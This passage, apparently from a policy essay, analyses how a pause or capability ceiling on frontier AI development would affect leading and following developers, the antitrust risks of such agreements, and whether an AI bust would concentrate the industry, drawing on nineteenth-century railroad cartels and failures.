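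| Rule | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 78 | 66 |
| Only the leader stops | 60 | 66 |
| Nobody may go above 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both stop | 60 | 48 |

The critics' argument fits the last rule best. The gap stays at 12 points, but the follower can no longer catch up by copying the leader's methods. The leader can keep selling the better model while it saves money on training. If the follower has $3 billion in cash and must pay $250 million a month for staff and computing, it runs out of money within a year.

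A ceiling would let followers catch up, which might create a different danger. Several developers would be level when the ceiling was lifted, and a close race can tempt them to cut back on safety. Raising the ceiling in small steps, each depending on safety tests, would reduce the advantage of rushing at the end.

The effects of a slowdown should be compared with what would happen without one. Two developers already take most AI start-up revenue, and the cost of staying at the frontier has risen enormously. In Gahntz's Big AI scenario, each generation of models needs more computing, private data and capital than the last. If the industry is heading that way, continued racing would also shut out most newcomers, and a ceiling might keep the cost of entry from rising.

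A pause would support the critics' case if challengers raised less money and were acquired more often while the leaders' share of revenue grew faster than before. Amodei's side would need to show that developers used the extra time to find and fix serious problems, and that rivals outside the agreement did not move ahead. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 can't settle the question because its rivals had not agreed to stop.

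An agreement among rival companies to build less, or later, could also violate the antitrust law that ended the railroad cartels. Amodei's second step would carry much less legal risk for the companies if the government set the pace, or if Congress passed a narrow exemption that did not let them discuss prices. Agreements among established firms need not keep newcomers out. Railroad foundings rose under the cartels because newcomers faced less competition. But the railroads agreed on prices and traffic, which left others free to build new lines, whereas a freeze that covered every AI developer would restrict building itself.

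### Would a bust do the same?

In November, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a railroad-style bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A developer that relied on investors would run out of money when those investors lost confidence, and companies with other sources of profit could buy what remained of it cheaply.

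The railroad record gives him some support. In 1870 the Boston and Maine owned three short branches, all of which it had built itself. Many small lines failed over the next two decades, and by 1890 it held all or part of 21 other railroads. Only one American railroad operated more than 1,000 miles of track in 1870, compared with forty in 1890.

But bankruptcy also produced strong competitors. New investors often bought a failed line for a fraction of what it had cost to build and ran it without the old debts. They could charge less than well-managed railroads that were still paying their debts, and some of those railroads then failed too.

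New owners would find it harder to revive an AI developer than a railway. Railway track stays in place and remains useful for decades, whereas AI chips lose much of their value within years and the best staff can leave before the sale. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* also argues that the conditions that spread the benefits of past booms widely are missing from the AI boom. It suggests that open-weight models could be an exception, since others could keep building on them after a crash.

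The few companies that own most AI computing would be well placed to buy failing developers. Wheeler said at a panel in December 2025 that three companies controlled two thirds of AI computing (Broadband Breakfast, *Brookings Panelists*, 2025). Antitrust officials may find such purchases hard to block, because American merger policy makes an exception for a company that would otherwise fail and has no other suitable buyer. Officials could prepare by deciding in advance which buyers they would accept and by asking developers to keep their models and records in a form that a smaller company could take over.

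Wheeler would be right if most failing developers went to the three or four largest technology companies, but wrong if new owners relaunched them as independent competitors or if their staff quickly founded replacements, as bankers did after the mergers of the 1990s.
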